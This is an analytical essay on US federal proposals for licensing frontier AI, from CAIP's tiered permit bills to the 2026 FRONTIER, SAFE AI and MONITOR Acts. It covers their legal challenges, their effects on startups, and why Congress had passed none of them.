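Three officials, chosen at random from a pool that the bill calls "AI Judges," would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, attempts by hired hackers to break in, a limit on compute, watermarks or liability insurance. They would have 60 days, though the bill allows for cases where the agency can't meet that deadline.

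Renting 4,000 chips that sit idle during a sixty-day review would cost a company about $11.5 million, more than the entire training run. The company can apply for the first three permits together, but officials can't judge the final version until training is over, so two full reviews would add four months to a six-week project. A prudent company would therefore apply before training whenever it thought its model might reach 80%. That would suit CAIP, since it would make developers think about a model's abilities in advance.

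A company refused a license could appeal to a board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Thezvi objects that criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, whereas the worse error here is approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, noted that it partly addresses this by giving a second agency official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for being too lenient, although confidentiality rules could get in the way.

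CAIP's bill has counterparts to three of the four license conditions on Blumenthal and Hawley's page of principles. The training and deployment plans amount to risk management, the evidence of alignment would have to come from tests, and applicants earn points for a plan to detect and report incidents. The rubrics that thezvi lists contain nothing on the fourth condition, data governance, probably because CAIP cared about catastrophes while the senators also cared about privacy and consumers. The senators' page, in turn, has no condition about stolen weights, physical security or a model that escapes during training.

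### The agency and its powers

The bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The agency could hire faster than most of the government and pay up to 150 percent of base salary for many posts. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules address Hawley's worry about companies capturing their regulators, but they also exclude most people who have recently trained a large model from these posts. Private evaluators could supply some of that knowledge if they faced looser rules.

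Much of the controversy was about how far the agency could act without Congress or the courts. Congress normally has a waiting period to review a major new rule before it takes effect, but the agency's head could skip this to contain a major security risk. Congress could still strike the rule down, but the agency could then issue a similar one if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. thezvi defended the power to skip the waiting period and called the power to reissue a rule "shenanigans." A judge could set aside a rule that made the criteria stricter only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

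The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's agreement. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and halt all frontier AI work. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency's head could also close the whole frontier industry for six months without the President. CAIP's director replied that such an order would lapse after two months unless the President approved it (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*), though this would still let one official stop the industry for two months. thezvi, who dislikes emergency powers, saw no better way to stop a system that was about to do great harm, and expected a President to act then with or without a statute.

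Anyone harmed by a frontier system could sue its developer. Liability would be strict, with an exception for honest mistakes, and "joint and several," so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehavior. This is the strongest form of Hawley's proposal to let people sue, and thezvi thought it probably went too far. Insurance matters more than the exact standard. A startup that contributed to a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make it more careful unless an insurer with more to lose were checking its work.

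The criminal penalties would give developers who expect a refusal a reason not to apply, a flaw that would be easy to fix. Training a system after officials have rejected the application would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, as would breaking an emergency order or knowingly lying on an application. Using or improving a frontier model without applying would be only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison.

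### Who could afford to wait

Casado and Ng told the senators in December 2023 that licenses protect large companies from competition. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, and that one of the benefits is control over who may enter the market.

CAIP responded by promising support for small businesses and waiving application fees for research and open-source projects. But the fee is probably the smallest cost. A large laboratory can move its 4,000 chips to another approved project while it waits, whereas a startup with one model has to cover its expenses for 60 days while idle. The rubrics would also give points for an applicant's resources and reputation, which a new company lacks. In CAIP's favor, a permit covers one model rather than the company that built it, so an established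 firm would have to go through the same review for each model. A shorter deadline and no points for reputation would have helped newcomers more than a waived fee.

### Skill and speed

Blumenthal warned in May 2023 that any new agency without money and scientific expertise would be helpless against the companies' scientists. Under CAIP's process, officials would have had to judge, among other things, a company's theory of how its model's abilities would develop, a subject the companies' own researchers often get wrong.

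An experienced political organizer whom thezvi consulted called the bill a very good first version, but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency, because an existing one would already have offices, lawyers and enforcement staff. thezvi was unsure, since a new agency might move faster and attract better people. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes of a later OpenAI proposal that a gate is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that operates it. But she also thinks that government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones, so lack of capacity is as much a reason to pay for expertise as to avoid licensing.

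In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, called this a de facto licensing scheme. Critics of CAIP's bill had compared a slow agency with a market in which companies release what they like. But if a government will block models anyway once it is frightened enough, it is fairer to compare officials who must meet a deadline, give reasons and face an appeal with officials whom no licensing statute binds.

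### Points for reputation

The bill left the scoring to the agency. This was deliberate, because a test that is good one year may be useless two years later. As a result, though, applicants could not know in advance what would be enough to get a permit. Chilson complained that officials could attach conditions arbitrarily. thezvi was particularly worried about the points for reputation and for "willingness" to carry out safety plans, because a hostile administration could use them to deny a permit to, say, Elon Musk.

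thezvi also described the difficulty on the other side. If anyone who meets a fixed list of requirements is entitled to a permit, a company determined to evade the purpose of the law will satisfy the list and ignore everything else, so the list has to be very strict for everybody. If officials may judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, the rules can be lighter, but the officials can favor their friends.

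CAIP's safeguards (random panels, appeals and a ban on owning AI stocks) make bribery and private favors harder. They do much less against pressure from the President. The President appoints the agency's head, who appoints the judges.

Adding up points also creates a safety problem. Suppose the agency scored the seven groups of deployment criteria from 0 to 10 and required 50 points out of 70. A model that scored zero on catastrophic risk and full marks on everything else would pass with 60. Minimum scores on each criterion would prevent this and leave less room for favoritism, because a refusal would have to name the criterion that the applicant failed. thezvi wanted more of the items to be firm requirements for similar reasons.

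### Open weights and the deployment permit

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't trace its users, monitor it, shut it down, keep it out of particular countries or prevent anyone from modifying it. Since users can train away its safety behavior, evidence that the original was well aligned offers little assurance. By thezvi's count, an open-weight model would fail five of eight deployment criteria, so the bill should have banned high-concern open-weight models outright.

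CAIP's bill required officials to weigh the risk that an open model cannot be withdrawn against the benefits of open development, and barred automatic decisions either way. Chilson read the text as forcing open-source projects to verify every user's identity and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe called this false, citing the fee waiver and regulators' duty not to disadvantage open approaches. Neither provision specifies how a developer could satisfy a rubric about tracing users. A developer might satisfy it by keeping a list of approved users, but would then no longer be publishing the weights.

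The disagreement soon applied to real models, since two versions of Llama 3.1 would probably have been in the high-concern tier. An agency that followed the rubrics would have refused both. If those models were harmless, then 80% on a benchmark was too low a threshold for the tier. That is an objection to CAIP's numbers, whereas the view that no model should ever need this permission is an objection to any license with a deployment test.

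Chilson also listed weather forecasting among the systems the agency would govern, and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempts it. On thezvi's reading, the developer of a large weather model would still have to file the fast-track form with the agency but would avoid the full process.

### Permission to publish

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called CAIP's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it takes place, and American courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment. The argument applies to AI only if publishing a model counts as speech.

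The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Posting the software on the internet counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression. The panel held that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding decision.

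In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could justify the export rules. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

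Model weights are a harder case than any of these. They are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly limited its ruling to source code. A court that followed *Corley* would probably accept some restrictions on weights because of what they enable people to do. But the programs that train or run a model are written in ordinary source code, and a court would be more likely to strike down a bill that stopped researchers from publishing them.

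The licensing process matters as much as the status of weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt judicial review and a censor who bears the burden of justifying the ban. The 60-day deadline and appeals in CAIP's bill do better than the encryption rules on the first two points, but the developer would have to prove that its model is safe. The Court has been more lenient with permits that do not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for events in a public park, it did not require those safeguards but still expected clear standards for officials. Points for "reputation" would be hard to defend under either case. The hardware permit regulates equipment, and the training permit mostly regulates an industrial process, so "abjectly unconstitutional" is too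 strong for the bill as a whole. The deployment permit for published weights is the most open to challenge.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines legal challenges to limits on AI development under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It reaches a similar overall conclusion, that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers anticipate these challenges. The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so a developer who claimed unfair treatment by a federal agency would rely on the Fifth.

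CAIP expected a challenge under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Its bill therefore expressly authorized the agency to make policy judgments about AI safety, which would probably have helped. The bill's limit on judicial review looked weaker after June 2024, when the Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. CAIP also asked judges who found part of the act unconstitutional to amend it to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution permits. thezvi liked the idea, but courts usually strike out invalid text and leave the rewriting to Congress.

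### Private auditors before the permit

CAIP's 2025 version, the Responsible AI Act, took most of the testing away from the government. According to the Center for AI Policy, a new Frontier AI Administration would review the independent auditors' findings and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The agency could therefore overrule a lenient auditor.

This arrangement partly addresses the complaint about skill, since the office would need people who can find flaws in an audit rather than a full staff of testers, whom private firms can hire at market salaries. The announcement also provides for compensating innocent parties after an emergency, which makes seizing hardware or weights easier to reconcile with the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

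The developer would still have to wait for permission, through two successive reviews. The office would rely mostly on the auditor's report to judge the model. The only permit in the announcement is for deployment, so the check would come after training. That is too late to address Bourgon's main fear, a model that is dangerous while still in the laboratory.

Auditors were also not ready for this role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as wide use of a company's non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up against attempts to deceive the auditor. A certificate at the lowest level would give CAIP's federal office little useful information.

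### Licensing the verifiers

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* contrasts that draft with government approval before deployment. Under both the draft and the bill, only the verification organizations that check developers would need a license.

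In the version filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm that wants to become a verifier submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get developers to correct problems, and how its methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce may license the firm only after finding that it is independent and that every part of the plan is adequate. The firm can lose its license if it departs from its plan, compromises its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. It can also lose its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

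Only the very largest developers would have to hire a verifier. The company with the $8 million training run would have no duties. The verifier could see unredacted records and question employees. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. A redacted copy of the report would become public within 30 days. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

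A developer could still release a model that its verifier thought unsafe. The bill's fines, up to $1 million a day, apply to failing to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to it or publish its findings. Regulations might make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise the government's main tool is an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

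The FRONTIER Act reverses the burden of proof in CAIP's 2024 bill, which required developers to show that a model was safe before using it. The Secretary must instead show that a catastrophe is imminent. This removes the delay that hurts small companies and avoids most of the prior-restraint problem, but it also prevents the government from refusing a model whose danger is serious and not yet imminent. The standard for verifiers is looser too. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous. However, the bill reaches further than a deployment permit by also requiring verifiers to assess the developer's internal use of its models.

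The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the bill because it would create a market that could attract former laboratory engineers, insurance experts and staff from government AI safety institutes. It traced the idea to "regulatory markets," a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark under which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

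When developers choose their own verifiers, competition may favor lenient ones. A strict verifier could lose clients, much as credit-rating agencies had reason to please the banks whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing a license reduces this incentive, but the penalty comes only after someone discovers the bad work, and for a rare catastrophe that may be too late or never. The bill would have Congress's auditors report on the verifiers' independence every year. Random assignment, which CAIP had used for its judges, would address the problem more directly.

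The verification duty would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty would take effect for the largest developers up to a year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its license. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized the July bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. CAIP's 2024 text had protected whistleblowers.

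By December 2026 the designs had begun to merge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, and report that all three would let the government block dangerous models and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act keeps the FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers but adds the permit that CAIP wanted, requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. These evaluators would not depend on the companies as clients, but it is unclear whether the government can hire enough capable people. Hashim and colleagues also point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

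## Getting to a vote: why no licensing proposal became law

None of the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 received a vote in Congress, even in committee. They stopped at different stages, so the explanation for one may not fit the others.

| Proposal | Where it stopped | What it needed next |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September 2023) | One page of principles | Legal text |
| CAIP's bills (April 2024 and April 2025) | Text by an outside group | A member of Congress to introduce it |
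| Warren–Graham, S. 2597 (July 2023) | Senate Judiciary Committee | A committee vote |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King, S. 5616 (December 2024) | Senate committee, fifteen days before the Congress ended | A hearing and a committee vote |
| For comparison: Thune–Klobuchar, S. 3312, which had no license (November 2023) | Senate calendar | Floor time |

Late obstacles, such as the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, can affect a bill before it reaches them, though they cannot have stopped these proposals directly. Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, wrote in May 2025 that most congressional offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing. Staff often asked what some other group thought of CAIP's policy, because the answer affected those chances. A bill that looks likely to fail a floor vote may therefore never find a sponsor.

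Green-Lowe's account is unusually detailed, but he wrote it to ask for donations when CAIP had less than a month of money left, so he had reason to present Congress as open to persuasion and his group as good at persuading it. It is most believable where he admits things that weaken that case.

### Missing text

Green-Lowe thinks people worried about AI safety wasted one good opportunity in the spring of 2023, when warnings from figures such as Altman and Bengio alarmed Congress. In his view, they had no concrete policy to offer and no network to push one. The dates mostly support him. CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and published its tiered bill almost eleven months after Altman's testimony. Blumenthal and Hawley had the attention of the press and the companies that September, but they did not follow their one-page framework with a bill.

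This explanation does not fit the bill from Warren and Graham, who announced a complete text, including an Office of Licensing, ten weeks after Altman's testimony. Graham was the senior Republican on the committee that received the bill, but the committee never voted on it. Little of the bill concerned AI, so its opponents may have had no view on licensing AI. CAIP's 2024 text is a clearer case because it dealt only with advanced AI. It was available for the last nine months of the Congress, and no member introduced it.

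### Eleven months of consultation

Schumer's process took up 329 days, or 45 percent of a two-year Congress, from the day he presented his plan on June 21, 2023, to the day his group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. The committees then had 233 days left, including the August recess and an election campaign. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that Schumer's group left most of the drafting to the committees. Committee chairs who knew the majority leader was preparing recommendations also had a reason to wait for them.

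But senators did not have to wait for the forums and the roadmap. Thune and Klobuchar filed their bill between the sixth and seventh forums. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it and nine other AI bills eleven weeks after the roadmap. None of the ten required a license to build or release a model. A committee that wanted to act could do so that quickly, so the delay matters less than what the committees chose to do with the time they had.

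### Committees and House leaders

In the Senate, the most active supporters of licensing were on Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, while the Commerce Committee did most of the work on AI bills. Commerce already had its own bill on risky AI systems, and the bill's sponsors had considered licensing and rejected it.

The House could do almost no business for three weeks after members removed Speaker Kevin McCarthy on October 3, 2023. In February 2024 his successor, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force on AI under Obernolte and Lieu. It published its report on December 17, 2024, 17 days before the Congress ended. The task force favored small steps, with existing agencies regulating AI in their own sectors. This is close to what IBM had asked for in 2023 and leaves little room for a licensing agency. Green-Lowe complains that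 the House report and the Senate roadmap mention "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismiss the danger.

Republican leaders were more direct. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in 2024 that he did not want government to get in the way of AI innovation, and according to news reports that summer, the leadership had ruled out new agencies and licensing requirements. This is good evidence that the House would have rejected a Senate licensing bill in late 2024. It explains less about 2023, when House leaders had not yet settled on a position. The Senate never sent them a licensing bill.

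The Senate became less favorable too. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025. That September he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Later that month, his committee received Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on mandatory testing.

### What the companies wanted

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023, while IBM doubted the need for a new agency and Andreessen Horowitz opposed licenses. In December 2023, Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI. Senators could therefore cite companies either for or against licensing.

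Lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent $24 million in 2024, according to Green-Lowe. That is 15 times the $1.6 million a year he gave as CAIP's bare minimum budget, but Meta lobbies on many subjects, and the total doesn't show how much concerned licensing. The comparison does show that the largest companies could afford many more meetings than CAIP could.

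In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, arguing in part that rules for the most advanced models should be federal. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency to the Senate, Altman told its Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adapted his message to a Senate with different politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes OpenAI's earlier open support for licensing and adds that the political winds have since "shifted dramatically."

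Altman's remark came after the 118th Congress had ended, so it cannot explain why that Congress did not act, but it does suggest that the support of 2023 was shallow. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have pressed any member to file a particular licensing bill. Without such pressure, a member who filed one would have faced the opponents alone.

### The executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 may have made a law seem less urgent, since members of Congress who feared dangerous models could point to work already under way. The order imposed reporting requirements, and in August 2024 the new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

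There is little direct evidence for this effect, and some against it. Five weeks after the order, Bourgon and Bengio asked senators for stronger rules, and Bourgon pointed out a gap in the order. Romney and three colleagues published their licensing framework six months after the order and took their threshold from it, which helped them with the hardest part of the definition.

The order probably did more harm by making the subject partisan. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called "dangerous". After that, a Republican who proposed a compute threshold or compulsory reports to the Commerce Department was backing something close to what the party's candidate had promised to abolish.

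President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. If the order had been reducing demand for a law, demand should then have risen. Congress showed no sign of this that year, but control of the White House and the Senate had changed at the same time, so the revocation is a poor test of the order's effect.

The election came too late to explain what happened before the middle of 2024, but it explains the events of 2025 much better. Green-Lowe describes CAIP's second bill as "more Republican-friendly," with more work for private auditors and less for a federal agency. Hawley and Blumenthal replaced their licensing proposal with a testing program.

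### A Congress that passed little

Green-Lowe says the bills CAIP helped to edit failed because Congress was historically slow. The 118th Congress enacted 274 public laws, down from 362 in the previous one. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing a Brennan Center for Justice tracker, reports that members introduced more than 150 AI bills and none became law, though Congress put some AI provisions into its annual defense bills.

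If more than 150 AI bills failed, the failure of the few that proposed licensing needs no special explanation. Their failure to get a committee vote does need explaining, because many other AI bills got one. Congress's general slowness explains why Thune and Klobuchar's bill died on the calendar, but not why committees passed over S. 2597 or why CAIP's proposal had no sponsor.

Even this Congress could move quickly against a technology company when leaders of both parties wanted to. Members of the House introduced a bill on March 5, 2024, to force the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or lose access to the American market. President Biden signed its provisions into law on April 24 as part of a larger package.

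Congress also passed a narrow AI bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act in time. The sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, and it became law in May 2025. The law firm Steptoe (2025) lists it as the only enacted law in its December 2025 tracker of federal AI legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked for a ban on sexual deepfakes in their framework, so Congress did enact something like one of the parts that did not depend on an agency or a definition of advanced AI.

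### What 406 meetings achieved

CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by May 2025, about 18 a month since its launch. Its two lobbyists had 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees to cover, and they tried to meet with most AI policy staff for half an hour once a quarter. The group also held 20 events and brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to staff.

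Green-Lowe counts three cases in which offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices because he said doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. CAIP had real access to congressional offices, but no member introduced its own bill.

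Several of his admissions help explain why. Many staff members had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. When he raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, he got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. Staff listened politely to the idea of compulsory audits, but he thought any binding duty on American developers was at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. If he was right, a licensing requirement was even harder to get Congress to consider in 2024.

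CAIP was also too small for the job during the Congress that mattered most. Much of the volunteer team left after the first professional staff arrived in winter 2023. Green-Lowe then had to write the legislation, run the group, hire staff and raise money. CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025, the month the 118th Congress ended.

In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure checks after half-hour calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, two major funders of AI safety work, were among those that turned it down. Green-Lowe thought that CAIP's reputation among donors had quietly collapsed and that the donors were mistaken. A lobbyist who commented on his appeal suspected that hostile press coverage of the donors behind AI safety groups had made some of them wary, but did not know whether it had affected CAIP's donors.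 In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, and by September it had shut down.

Green-Lowe expected Congress to act either under pressure from a mass movement or after a disaster or near miss, and he wanted CAIP to have a bill and a network ready for that moment. Alarming incidents came in 2026, and members of Congress produced several long bills within months, but CAIP no longer existed. The idea of granting permits after outside audits has returned, so others may have borrowed from CAIP, but there is no public evidence of a direct link. Interest recovered without CAIP, which suggests that events mattered more than preparation.

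### The states as a test

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but Congress has not. Comparing the state laws with the federal proposals can show how much the licensing requirement contributed to the proposals' failure.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued violators, but no official would have approved models in advance. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters.

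Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval and the state cannot block a release. These lighter duties may partly explain why Newsom accepted a definition he had criticized in 2024, but he had also asked a group of experts for advice in the meantime, and Anthropic supported the new bill.

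New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. She and the legislature had agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it too relies on disclosure and does not require a license.

SB 1047 shows that a bill can fail even without a license requirement if companies think it exposes them to enough liability, and the two later laws show that disclosure requirements can pass. These cases do not show that licensing was what stopped bills in Congress, since neither state voted on a license. Beyer and Eshoo's transparency bill of December 2023 would have required less of companies than SB 53 does, and it never left committee, so something besides licensing was stopping federal bills. Part of the explanation is that Democrats controlled both state legislatures, and neither state requires three-fifths of its senate to end a debate.

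State laws also changed what companies wanted from Washington. In 2023 no state regulated the most advanced models, so a company that opposed federal rules could ask Congress to do nothing. Once California and New York had passed laws, the same company had a reason to want one national law, as long as it replaced the state ones.

### Eighteen days in June

While Congress debated, the executive branch stopped a leading AI model without a licensing statute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to vet the most advanced AI for up to a month before release. Ten days later, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a new federal directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version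 of Mythos, that same week. It had kept Mythos to a small group because of the model's hacking abilities.

The government used export controls. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied inside the country because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic probably disabled both models for everyone because a company can hardly check every customer's citizenship quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) also reported the shutdown in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

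The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Some critics called this licensing in practice, though Anthropic had not applied for anything and said the directive did not specify the security concern. Commerce probably relied on the main export control statute. If so, the company had little recourse in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under that law from ordinary judicial review.

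Anthropic objected to the process but agreed that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent and fair statute. In July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. Lieu's office also noted then that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

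### Preemption

For much of 2025 and 2026 Congress argued less about licenses than about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law.

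According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), administration officials had for months mostly dismissed the security risks of AI and concentrated on blocking state laws, but their statements shifted noticeably after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, the Future of Privacy Forum noted, so SB 53 was an obvious target. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would leave the country worse off. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls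 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, but considered it the best chance so far for significant federal action.

Seven weeks later the sponsors filed the part on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would still set uniform national standards to replace what Scott Peters, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, called a "fifty-state patchwork." Peters had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but cosponsored this bill on much the same subject, which suggests that some Democrats had objected more to state rules than to regulation itself.

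Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Thune and Klobuchar's bill had stopped at the same stage in 2024. Thune, who had once asked Schumer for floor time, was by then the Senate majority leader and controlled floor time himself.

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), which relied on Reuters. Two days after that report, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Thune and Schumer for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute,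 Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In 2024, CAIP had been nearly alone in asking for binding standards.

Companies were still divided, and sometimes a single company's positions seemed to conflict. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim is a critic with a clear view of what the law should do, and a leaked draft may not be a company's final position. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that government should be able to block unsafe models.

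### December 2026

The newest proposals ask for much more than Congress would discuss in 2024.

| Proposal | Must government approve a release? | Effect on stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | No | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No, but emergency suspension | Overrides them | Filed as H.R. 9925 |
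| FRONTIER Act, revised | No, but government can block dangerous models | Leaves them in place | Put forward by Trahan without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Leaves them in place | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Leaves them in place | Announced by Schiff on December 3 |

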